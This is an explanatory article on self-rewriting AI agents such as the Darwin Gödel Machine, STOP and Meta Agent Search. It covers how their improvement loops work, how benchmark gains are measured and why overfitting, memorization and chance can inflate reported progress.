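# How far self-rewriting AI agents improve over successive generations

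## How a self-rewriting agent works and how its progress is measured

A self-rewriting AI agent is a program that uses a language model both to do tasks and to edit the program's own code. The model itself usually stays unchanged, while the agent edits the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call and the order in which the work proceeds. Researchers have built several such systems, most of them for programming, and run them for many rounds, with later rounds building on code from earlier ones. Benchmark scores rise during these runs and more than double in some. It is unclear how long scores can keep rising, because the unchanged model's abilities may limit what any program around it can achieve.

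### Base model, scaffold and agent

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold, and can act on a task over several steps. The base model is a language model that is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training produced) do not change during the run. The scaffold is the program that calls the model, including its prompts, tools, workflow, memory and checks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field of self-improving AI by whether a system updates its weights or its scaffold. Weight updates are slower and harder to undo than scaffold updates, but more stable.

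The self-rewriting system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a very simple coding agent, which shows what Σ contains. The agent had one prompt and two tools. Its base model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in 2024. The prompt gives the location of a code repository, a description of the problem and the way the repository runs its tests. One tool runs commands in a shell, the text interface of an operating system. The other views, creates and overwrites whole files only. The model asks for a tool, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step.

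To change one line of a thousand-line file with the file tool, the model has to write out the whole file again, though it can sometimes use a shell command instead. The system eventually wrote itself a more convenient tool that replaces one string with another. This is a self-modification, an edit that an agent makes to its own scaffold without changing the model's weights.

A benchmark score therefore measures the whole agent, not just the model. The research group Epoch AI runs many models through a common scaffold. The changelog of its *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may use. When the group retested key models, their scores rose significantly even though the models had not improved. The rise cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone, because all three things changed at once.

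### The loop

Most self-rewriting systems repeat the same loop, and each pass through it is an iteration. An iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine runs as follows.

1. The system picks an agent to edit. At the start there is only one. Later it draws at random from the archive, its stored collection of earlier agents, with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A language model looks for a weakness. OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task that the agent failed, along with the agent's code, and proposes one general improvement. It writes the proposal in the form of an issue report, the kind of note that programmers file when software lacks a feature.
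3. The agent edits the code. It receives the issue report as an ordinary programming task, except that the repository is its own source code.
4. The system tests the new agent on benchmark tasks: 10 at first, to see whether it can still edit code at all, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, the more expensive of the two benchmarks in the study, only an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two goes on to another 140.
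5. The system keeps the new agent or throws it away.

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the last step as a rule: if the system accepts the proposed agent, it replaces the current one; otherwise the current agent stays. Systems differ greatly in what they accept. Some accept a new agent only if it scores higher. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts any new agent that runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it is worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of the new agents in its main run met these requirements.

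The meta agent is the agent or program that writes new agents. In the loop above, the meta agent is also the agent being improved, which is why the process might sustain itself. If an edit makes the agent a better programmer, its next edit should be better too, because editing an agent is programming. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It may not always hold, since fixing a bug in a web framework and redesigning an agent are different tasks.

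Python can express any computation, so the programming language doesn't limit what the scaffold could become. An agent could in principle write a script that trains a new base model, though Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the cost. In practice, the weights, the benchmark tasks and the time limits stay fixed, as does the sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code away from the rest of the computer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent also can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the diagnosis by o1 is a separate step outside the agent. The system sometimes uses more than one base model. On Polyglot, the second benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) edited the code while OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved the test tasks.

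### From proof to testing

The idea is much older than language models. In a 1966 essay, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ren and colleagues note in their history of the subject that Good offered no algorithm for this.

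Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, supplied one on paper. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, for example the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher goes through candidate rewrites and candidate proofs until it has proved this inequality for one of them:

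u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

The rewrite runs only after the inequality is proved, and it may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side, which represents continuing the search, includes every better rewrite that the searcher might still find, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting for one of those is not worthwhile. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a small improvement that it should have passed over. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite proved in this way globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

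The machine must therefore ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle, because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that need more time or memory than the machine has. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a change that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast, because the benefit is clear without an exact calculation of utility.

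The benefit of an edit to a language-model agent can rarely be proved in advance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect of adding even an apparently useful tool, such as one for running tests, depends on the model's training and the task, and that a tool suited to one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has a usable set of axioms for deriving how a large language model will respond to a reworded prompt. Practical systems therefore make the edit, run the new agent on a benchmark and check its score.

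This gives up the guarantee. On a 60-task test, each task counts for 1.7 percentage points, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so a small difference between two agents' scores may be due to chance. A search guided by scores can also get stuck when every nearby edit lowers the score, even if a much better design is several edits away. Testing is expensive too. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on that benchmark cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. That run produced 80 new agents, a small sample of the possible programs.

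### Four curves from one run

Studies of these systems report progress in several ways, and the same run can look quite different in each. The table below shows an invented run that begins with a starting agent and produces one new agent in each of five iterations. "Score" is the percentage of tasks an agent solves in the set that guides the search. Held-out tasks are those not used to propose or select the edits. An agent's generation is the number of successive edits between it and the starting agent.

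| Agent | Parent | Generation | Score | Best so far | Average so far | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | none | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 27 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 30 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 28 | 30 | 23.5 | 29 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 26 | 30 |

The best-so-far curve runs 20, 30, 30, 30, 30, 36. It can never fall, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly a matter of luck. If the experimenters had stopped after iteration 4, they would have reported a plateau, a stretch in which the best score no longer rises, but the score rose again in iteration 5. A flat stretch at the end of a real run might also have ended if the run had continued, and when a run stops usually depends on the cost of testing.

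The average curve shows how good the agents are as a group. Here it ends at 26, ten points below the best agent, because most edits had little effect or made the agent worse. Zhang and colleagues average only the agents that can still edit code, so broken agents do not lower their curve.

A lineage is the chain of ancestors from the starting agent to a given agent. The lineage of agent 5 consists of agents 0, 2 and 5, with scores of 20, 16 and 36. Agent 2 has the lowest score of the six agents, yet the best agent descends from it. A system that always edits its best version would have kept editing agent 1 and never built on agent 2. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, the score also dipped twice in the lineage of the final agent, at iterations 4 and 56.

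The final agent gains 9 points over the starting agent on the held-out tasks, compared with 16 on the tasks that guided the search. Agent 3 also beats agent 1 on the held-out tasks, reversing their earlier order. Zhou and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison, in which the updated and unchanged agents work on fresh tasks under the same conditions. Without it, an agent that has adapted to one set of tests can be mistaken for one that has improved in general. The numbers in this example are invented, but the Darwin Gödel Machine shows a similar gap. Its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50 tasks.

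The table also lists iterations and generations separately. After five iterations, the most heavily edited agents are only in generation 2, because the search branched. Eighty iterations would make 80 generations only if each iteration edited the agent produced by the previous one. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced its 80 agents two at a time on SWE-bench and four at a time on Polyglot, and agents made in parallel cannot be each other's ancestors. No lineage could therefore be longer than 40 edits on SWE-bench or 20 on Polyglot, and branching makes the real ones shorter. The number of iterations is only a count of attempts, so lineage length is a better measure of whether improvements build on one another.

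### The two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. The agent receives the text of an issue that a user filed and the code from before the fix. It must change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

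Tests of self-rewriting systems seldom use all 500 tasks. The first 60 tasks used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine come from only two of the 12 projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Paul Gauthier built it to test Aider, his coding assistant. Most exercises require a solution written from scratch in a single file, so an agent has less existing code to search through. Polyglot is also less widely known, so its answers are less likely to have been in a model's training data. Aider's public leaderboard allows a second try after the model has seen the test results from the first. Zhang and colleagues count only the first try, so their scores look low by comparison.

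Scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen considerably since the early self-rewriting agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% in 2025. According to OpenAI, the best score by any system was 80.9% by February 2026. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from Anthropic's own documents lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

Part of that rise has little to do with skill. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name that isn't given in the issue. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 95.5% must be passing about 60 of them, presumably by guessing the hidden requirements or by having memorized the published fix. OpenAI found direct evidence of memorization, since all the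 leading models it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark for these reasons, and Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats the reversal as the most visible case of a wider problem with coding leaderboards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still has a section on SWE-bench Verified, along with three newer variants.

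A score of 50% from 2025 is therefore outdated as a measure of absolute performance, but the difference between two agents' scores is more reliable. When both agents use the same frozen model on the same tasks, they share whatever the model retained from training, so most of the gap between their scores comes from the scaffold.

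## An improver program that is run on its own code: the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), first published in October 2023, is one of the earliest and smallest self-rewriting systems. Its scaffold is a single Python function, with no shell or file tools, that takes a program, calls a language model and returns what should be a better program. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024) call such a function an improver in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. An improver is itself a program, so it can take its own code as input.

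### The improver and its score

An improver I has three inputs: a utility u, a solution s and a language model L. The solution is the source code of some program. The utility is a function that scores such programs, together with a text description of the function, usually its source code. The output is a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much higher than u(s)

A task is a pair (u, s), that is, a way of scoring programs and a program to start from. To tell good improvers from bad ones, STOP also needs a score for improvers. This is the meta-utility û, the average score of the programs that an improver produces over a set D of tasks:

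û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

Suppose an improver works on the same weak program five times and returns programs that score 50%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 100%. Its meta-utility is 65%.

The meta-utility is also a function that scores programs, so improving an improver is a task like any other. STOP starts from a hand-written seed improver I₀ and repeats one update:

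I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The old improver appears twice on the right, as the program that does the improving and as the program being improved. One round goes as follows.

1. The current improver puts its own source code into a prompt, along with the description of the meta-utility.
2. The language model writes several candidate rewrites.
3. The meta-utility tries out each candidate. It runs the candidate as an improver on the downstream tasks (the ordinary problems in D) and averages the scores of the programs that come back.
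4. The current improver picks one candidate, normally the one with the highest meta-utility, and that candidate runs the next round.

No step outside the improver accepts or rejects the result. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, STOP rewrites the search method itself, so a later improver may generate, compare and select candidates quite differently from the seed improver. Only the meta-utility, the limits on model calls and the number of rounds stay the same.

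### The seed improver

The seed improver is very simple. Its prompt gives the model the role of an expert computer scientist, includes the current solution and the scoring function, and requests an improved solution whose main idea is "novel and non-trivial". The improver collects several answers to this prompt, extracts the code from each, scores it and returns the best.

Zelikman and colleagues kept the seed short partly to save money and partly to leave the model free to invent. Short code is also easier to follow when an improver rewrites itself, because the prompt then contains a program that contains a prompt with slots for another program.

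The seed compares the new candidates only with one another, not with the original solution, so it returns one of them even if they are all worse than the original.

### What the model sees

The seed's prompt is a template with two slots, one for a solution and one for the description of a utility. When an improver works on a downstream task, the slots hold that task's program and scoring code. When it works on itself, they hold the improver's code and the description of the meta-utility, which defines the score as an average over downstream tasks without identifying them.

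The language model therefore sees the downstream task while a candidate improver is being tested, but not while it is rewriting the improver. If it saw the task while rewriting, it could put a good solution or a strong hint directly into the improver, which would raise the score without making the improver better at improving anything else. Selection can still favor improvers that happen to suit the task, because the scores come from that task.

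A generalization bound in the paper addresses this kind of overfitting. Suppose the n training tasks are independent draws from some larger population of tasks, and û̄ is an improver's true average over that population. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every improver of at most l characters satisfies

|û(I) − û̄(I)| < ε, where ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. The bound is reassuring only when there are very many tasks. For a program of 1,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 and five tasks, ε is about 30, although scores run only from 0 to 1. To bring ε down to 0.1 would take about 460,000 tasks. In practice the evidence has to come from tests on fresh problems.

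### Learning parity with noise

The main experiment used a single downstream task, learning parity with noise. In each instance, the label of a ten-bit string depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of positions is odd or even. The subset is the same for every string in the instance, and each position has a 30% chance of belonging to it. A program receives 100 labeled strings, with about 5% of the labels flipped, and has to predict the correct labels of 20 new strings. Random guessing gets about half of them right.

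Zelikman and colleagues chose the task because it is hard, quick to test and not widely known, which makes it less likely that the model will reproduce a memorized solution. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists for long strings. But ten bits have only 1,024 possible subsets, so a program can try them all and keep the one that best fits the 100 examples. This almost always finds the hidden subset, so the best achievable score is close to 100%. A plateau well below that would come from the search or the model's programming rather than the task.

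The base model was a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The utility was a program's average accuracy on 20 instances. The set D contained five identical copies of the task, so the meta-utility averaged over the improver's randomness, not over different kinds of problem. After each round, the experimenters measured the improver's meta-utility again on 50 instances not used in the search. They ran the procedure five times and averaged the results.

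The seed improver started at 61%, and the mean score then rose over rounds one to three. The paper shows the later scores only on a graph, so there is no exact published figure for the rise.

Two hand-written baselines, each averaged over ten runs, give the starting score some context:

| Improver | What it does | Meta-utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One attempt at an improvement, with no scoring | 57.7% ± 3.0% (49.6% ± 3.5% if failed runs count) |
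| Seed | Several attempts at once; returns the best | 61% |
| Greedy iteration | As many attempts as allowed, keeps the best, then repeats from there while calls remain | 64.2% ± 0.9% |

Greedy iteration is an obvious change to the seed that takes only a few lines of code, and it raises the score by about three points, from 61% to 64.2%. A self-written improver therefore has to score above 64.2% to show an improvement that a simple loop would not provide. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts write by hand.

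This curve shows the average score of the current improver, so it can fall, unlike a best-so-far curve, and it did fall with two weaker models.

### Better at the task, or better at improving?

Rising scores can mean that later improvers are better, or only that they started from a better program. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, 2026) show that these explanations cannot be separated when the improver and the program it works on change together. They propose giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and budget, then comparing the results.

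STOP's meta-utility automatically compares improvers from identical starting points at a matched budget, because every improver gets the same weak parity program, the same model and the same limits. Chen and colleagues examined 20 established works on self-improvement, eight of which claim a better improver. Of those eight, only STOP included such a comparison. They record its result as mixed.

However, the comparison measures how well the improvers improve parity programs, while the recursion depends on how well they improve other improvers. Researchers could test that directly by giving the seed and the third-round improver the same improver to rewrite and comparing the successors. Another useful control would be a run in which the unchanged seed did all the rewriting. If performance rose just as fast in that run, self-application would have added nothing. Neither of the two baselines tests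 this, since both measure fixed improvers on the parity task.

Zelikman and colleagues worked out a score that includes skill at self-improvement. It is based on flipping a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, the program works on a downstream task and the process ends. On tails, the program works on itself, and the coin is flipped again for its successor. The process takes 1/λ steps on average, so a small λ rewards programs whose descendants are also good. The researchers did not use this score in the experiments because it takes more computation to evaluate.

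### Why a run can get worse

The mean over five runs rose, but an individual run may not improve. One reason is that improving a parity program and improving an improver take different skills. A parity program is a short numerical function, while an improver contains prompts, calls to a model and code that handles other code. A search method that works well on parity programs may damage an improver. The damage shows up in the meta-utility only after the rewrite, when the damaged improver does badly on parity.

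The other reason is chance. GPT-4 gives different answers to the same prompt, and the meta-utility averages only five trials, so a mediocre improver can get a lucky score. Picking the top scorer makes this worse because it favors lucky scores. By a formula that Chen and colleagues give for independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer among 25 equally good candidates will on average score about two standard deviations above its true level. Testing on 50 fresh instances keeps most of this luck out of the reported curve, but it happens after the search has chosen a candidate, so it can't prevent a wrong choice.

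STOP keeps only one improver at a time, with no archive of earlier ones, so the next round inherits any bad choice and the flawed improver has to fix itself. An improver could guard against this by storing several versions of a solution, including the original, and some of the self-written ones do. The seed improver doesn't, so this protection has to arise during the search.

In a single chain, each iteration is one generation. The chains were short. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver from the fourth iteration on other tasks, and the latest improver they print came from the tenth.

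The edits within these chains tended to get smaller. Early rounds often introduced a new search strategy, while later ones mostly refined it, for instance by storing results to avoid repeated work. The tenth-round improver is a partial exception because its method of alternating between bold and cautious attempts first appeared in the seventh round. These are impressions from reading the code, not measurements, but they are an early sign that returns may diminish even when the model is told to try something new every time.

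### Cost and other limits

Zelikman and colleagues do not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never improves. Another limitation is that the method needs a utility that takes little compute to evaluate and is easy to describe, and many useful tasks lack one.

Each round takes many model calls because the evaluations are nested. In the printed code, a round can evaluate the meta-utility up to 25 times. Each evaluation runs a candidate improver five times, and each of those runs can make up to five calls to the model, with up to five answers per call. The maximum is therefore 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 answers, which is consistent with the roughly 3,000 GPT-4 calls that the experimenters report for each round of each run. Three rounds in each of five runs took about 45,000 calls. Using a finished improver once takes at most 25 answers, so the improvement process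 is worthwhile only if the improver will be used many times.

Zelikman and colleagues gave expense as one reason for avoiding software-engineering benchmarks. A parity program can be scored in seconds, but a round of 3,125 SWE-bench tests would cost about $1.1 million at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 per 60-task test.

### What later systems kept

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids most of this computation by dropping the meta-utility and testing each agent directly on programming tasks. Its key assumption is that skill at those tasks carries over to editing agents, much as STOP goes from improving parity programs to improving improvers. The Darwin Gödel Machine also requires that new agents still be able to edit code. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) traces this rule to STOP and to Meta Agent Search, an early system in which a fixed agent designs others.

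Other researchers have also judged improvers by what they produce. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent follows a written procedure, called a meta-skill, to improve the instructions for particular tasks. A meta-skill's score is the average gain of the improved instructions over the original ones. The agent then uses the same procedure to revise the meta-skill itself. STOP averages final scores instead of gains, but over a fixed set of tasks the two measures rank candidates identically, because every candidate starts from the same scores.

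Later systems also make the search procedure editable. *Escher-Loop* (2026) describes optimizer programs that rewrite the code that builds their own prompts. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) groups STOP with Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which one editable program contains both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that edits it.

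## A fixed designer with a growing record of designs: Meta Agent Search

STOP's experiments did not include a run in which one unchanged improver did all the rewriting. In Meta Agent Search, first published in August 2024, a language model with fixed instructions writes every new agent, and only the record of earlier agents in its prompt changes between iterations. Because the designer never improves, any rise in scores must come from the record or the number of attempts.

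### Search space, search algorithm and evaluation function

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, built the system to demonstrate a research area that they named in the paper's title. They describe every method in this area by three components:

- The search space is the set of agents that the method can express. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, changes only the wording of prompts, so it can never find an agent with a different workflow.
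- The search algorithm decides which agents to try. It has to find good designs quickly without getting stuck on the first decent one.
- The evaluation function scores each agent, usually by its accuracy on a set of validation tasks, though cost, speed or safety could count too.

Meta Agent Search searches over agents written in Python. Hu and colleagues chose code because it can express any agent, people can read it, and language models have been trained extensively to write it. Earlier systems represented agents as graphs, with model calls as nodes and the flow of text as edges. According to the emptysqua.re blog post *Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, graphs have the advantage that simple mathematics can estimate which change to a connection's weight will raise the score, while a designer working in code has to guess.

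### One iteration

A framework of fewer than 100 lines of code calls the base model and formats prompts. The meta agent only has to write one function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. The archive usually starts with several well-known agents designed by people. Each iteration then goes as follows.

1. The meta agent receives a description of the task domain, the framework code, examples of common coding mistakes, and every agent in the archive with its score. The prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent.
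2. The meta agent writes out its reasoning, a name for the design and the code of the forward function.
3. It checks its proposal twice. In the first check, it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is not novel enough, and looks for bugs. In the second, it revises the code again with the list of common mistakes.
4. The program tests the new agent on the validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
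5. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, however low the score is.

Meta Agent Search puts the whole archive in the meta agent's prompt instead of picking a parent for each new design. A new design can therefore borrow from several earlier ones or from none, which makes generations and lineages hard to count.

The meta agent uses the same model and instructions in every iteration. It is also an agent, so the method could in principle redesign it, but Hu and colleagues left this, which they call "higher-order ADAS", for future work. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper later used a fixed designer as a comparison to measure what self-modification adds.

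### The ARC run

The run that Hu and colleagues describe in most detail used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A typical puzzle shows three pairs of colored grids. The agent must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The agents answered by writing code for the rule. They could test this code on the example pairs first, a reliable way to reject many wrong answers.

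Hu and colleagues used only easy puzzles with grids of at most 5 by 5 squares. They used 20 puzzles to guide the search and 60 to test the agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o designed agents for 25 iterations, and the agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Every agent attempted each puzzle five times, so a test score is based on 300 attempts.

| Agent | How it works | Test score on ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Writes out its reasoning, then answers | 6.0 ± 2.7 |
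| Self-consistency | Combines five chain-of-thought answers | 8.0 ± 3.2 |
| Self-Refine | Criticizes and revises its answer up to five times | 6.7 ± 2.7 |
| Debate | Several copies with different roles argue for two rounds | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| Quality-diversity | Collects deliberately different answers, then combines them | 7.0 ± 2.9 |
| Best discovered agent | Five candidates, four critics, repeated revision | 13.7 ± 3.9 |

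The first five agents seeded the archive. The best discovered agent got 41 of its 300 attempts right, compared with 24 for the best seed. That is a large relative gain, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues also ranked the discovered agents by their accuracy on the test puzzles, so the best one's score is probably partly due to luck.

The winning design developed in stages. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers by chain of thought, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs reused this pattern. Iteration 5 introduced diverse feedback, iteration 11 added "experts" who each judge a specific quality of the code, such as efficiency or simplicity, and iteration 12 added feedback that imitates a human reviewer. None of the three ideas scored well immediately, but the best agent combined them all. A system that kept only agents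 that outscored their predecessors might have lost all three.

The finished agent prompts GPT-3.5 for five candidate programs, runs them on the example pairs and drops any that solve none. Each surviving program gets comments from the imitation human reviewer and from experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. The agent revises each program three times and ranks the results by how many examples they solve. A final model call uses the top three to produce the answer.

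This takes up to 5 + 5 × (1 + 3 + 3) + 1 = 41 model calls per puzzle, compared with five or six for self-consistency, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than better organization. The emptysqua.re review also questions whether the experts are useful, because ARC checks only whether the output grid is correct, not how efficient or readable the code is. Only an ablation that removes the experts could show whether they help.

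The published code gives another reason for doubt. Before each revision, it splits all the critics' comments into single words, removes duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. GPT-3.5 receives these words instead of the original sentences, so most of the detailed advice is lost.

### What the shape of the curve can show

The paper's graph of test accuracy marks five advances, and Hu and colleagues label each with a change of design:

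1. The agent plans a high-level strategy before working out the details.
2. It refines and combines several chains of thought (iteration 3).
3. It uses a dynamic memory, which allows more rounds of refinement.
4. It does the same on a larger scale.
5. It uses multiple critics. This is the best agent.

Most of the 25 iterations therefore brought no marked improvement, and the curve stays flat for long stretches between jumps. The last of the best agent's components appeared in iteration 12, so the agent itself can't have appeared earlier. The paper gives no numerical scores for the intermediate steps, many of which are probably smaller than the 3.9-point uncertainty around the final score.

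A curve like this looks like the result of accumulated learning, but independent attempts would produce a similar one. Suppose that the meta agent learned nothing and each new agent were a random draw from the same pool. The nth agent would then beat all earlier ones with probability 1/n. Over 25 iterations, the expected number of new highs, counting the first agent, would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25 ≈ 3.8,

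which is not far from the five marked advances. The chance that the best agent appeared after iteration 12 would be 13/25, or 52%. The history of the designs is better evidence that the archive mattered, because later agents clearly reused earlier ideas. But reusing ideas does not necessarily produce higher scores than starting afresh would.

### Four other benchmarks

Hu and colleagues ran separate searches of 30 iterations on four sets of questions, again with GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 inside the agents. DROP tests reading comprehension with questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage. MGSM contains grade-school math problems in several languages. MMLU covers general knowledge, and GPQA covers graduate-level science; both are multiple-choice. For GPQA, they used 32 questions to guide the search and 166 for testing, with five attempts at each question. For each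 of the other sets, they used 128 questions to guide the search and 800 for testing, with one attempt at each.

The table below gives test scores. Reading scores are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. Prompt optimization automatically changes the wording of the prompt and nothing else.

| Method | Reading | Math | General knowledge | Science |
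|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Prompt optimization | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive at the start | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The standard search beat the best hand-designed agent by 13.6 points in reading and 14.4 in math, but by only 3.7 in general knowledge and 3.0 in science. The last two gains are about as large as the statistical uncertainty of roughly 3 points either way. The science scores are also close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

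Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 knows enough to solve the reading and math questions but makes avoidable mistakes, which a better workflow can catch. In the other two domains, it often lacks the necessary facts. For example, one MMLU question asks for the name of a W-shaped constellation, and no arrangement of critics will help if the model has never learned the name "Cassiopeia". If this explanation is right, how much a search can gain depends on how many of the model's errors are avoidable.

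The runs in the last row of the table started without any hand-designed seeds, yet still beat the best hand-designed agent in every domain. They scored lower than the standard search in three domains, but 14.1 points higher in math. Hu and colleagues suspect that the seeds had narrowed the standard search and that math benefits from more varied approaches. Chance could explain part of the difference, since scores can vary considerably between runs of the search.

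### Does reading the archive help?

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the effect of the archive by varying only what the designer could read. They used the same four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the designer, GPT-3.5 inside the agents and 30 iterations per run. In the cumulative condition, the designer read all earlier agents, as in Meta Agent Search. In the parallel condition, it read only the seven hand-designed seeds, so each new agent was an independent attempt. In the evolutionary condition, it read the seven best agents so far.

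The table gives the test scores of the agents that did best on the tasks guiding the search, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best seed | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (math) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
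| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Reading the full archive was worse than ignoring all the discovered agents. On average, the cumulative search gained 3.2 points over the best seed, while the parallel search gained 6.9. Math accounts for almost three quarters of that difference. The other gaps are small for tests of 160 to 200 questions, so the safest conclusion is that the full archive did not visibly help on any test and seriously hurt performance in math.

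The parallel method, which makes thirty independent attempts and keeps the best, did about as well as the evolutionary method, which builds on its own results. On the tasks that guided the search, the best agents from the evolutionary method averaged 60.3, against 60.0 for the parallel method. On the test questions, they averaged 55.2 against 55.9. El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary method works best, but that holds only on the tasks that guided the search.

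The study does not establish why the full archive hurts. The growing prompt may fill up with weak designs. The requirement for novelty could also be responsible, because the more designs the archive contains, the stranger a new one must be to differ from all of them. Either explanation fits the agents' average scores. The 15 best agents of each cumulative run averaged 22.4% on the math questions that guided the search, compared with 39.8% in the parallel runs.

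Later evidence also casts doubt on whether gains accumulate steadily. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reran Meta Agent Search on GPQA and found that validation accuracy often peaked early, then fell or leveled off. The search frequently rediscovered self-consistency under more elaborate names. A long search may work better on ARC because agents can test their code on the example pairs, while a science question offers no such check.

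More iterations do not always help newer designers either. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested whether AI agents can develop other agents on their own. Weak designers often committed early to a flawed approach and spent the remaining iterations fixing small errors in it. Successful designers tested less often and did more work between tests.

### Similar agents and the cost of finding them

A search that produces 30 agents could still be useful if they had different strengths, because a program could send each question to the agent most likely to solve it. El and colleagues measured how closely the agents' scores on individual questions matched. The agents tended to succeed on the same questions, especially in the evolutionary condition. The cumulative agents were the least alike, but partly because the measure makes agents with high scores look similar. A second measure showed the same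 trends.

The 90 agents from three parallel runs together solved 95.9% of the questions at least once, averaged over the four benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for the cumulative runs and 94.4% for the evolutionary runs. These percentages overstate what a perfect choice of agent could reliably achieve, because when 90 agents guess among four options, at least one will almost always be right.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the search had an upfront cost of about $500 for the ARC run and $300 for each of the others, mostly for testing agents. As the archive grows, the prompt gets longer and the cost of designing each new agent rises linearly, so the total design cost grows roughly with the square of the number of iterations.

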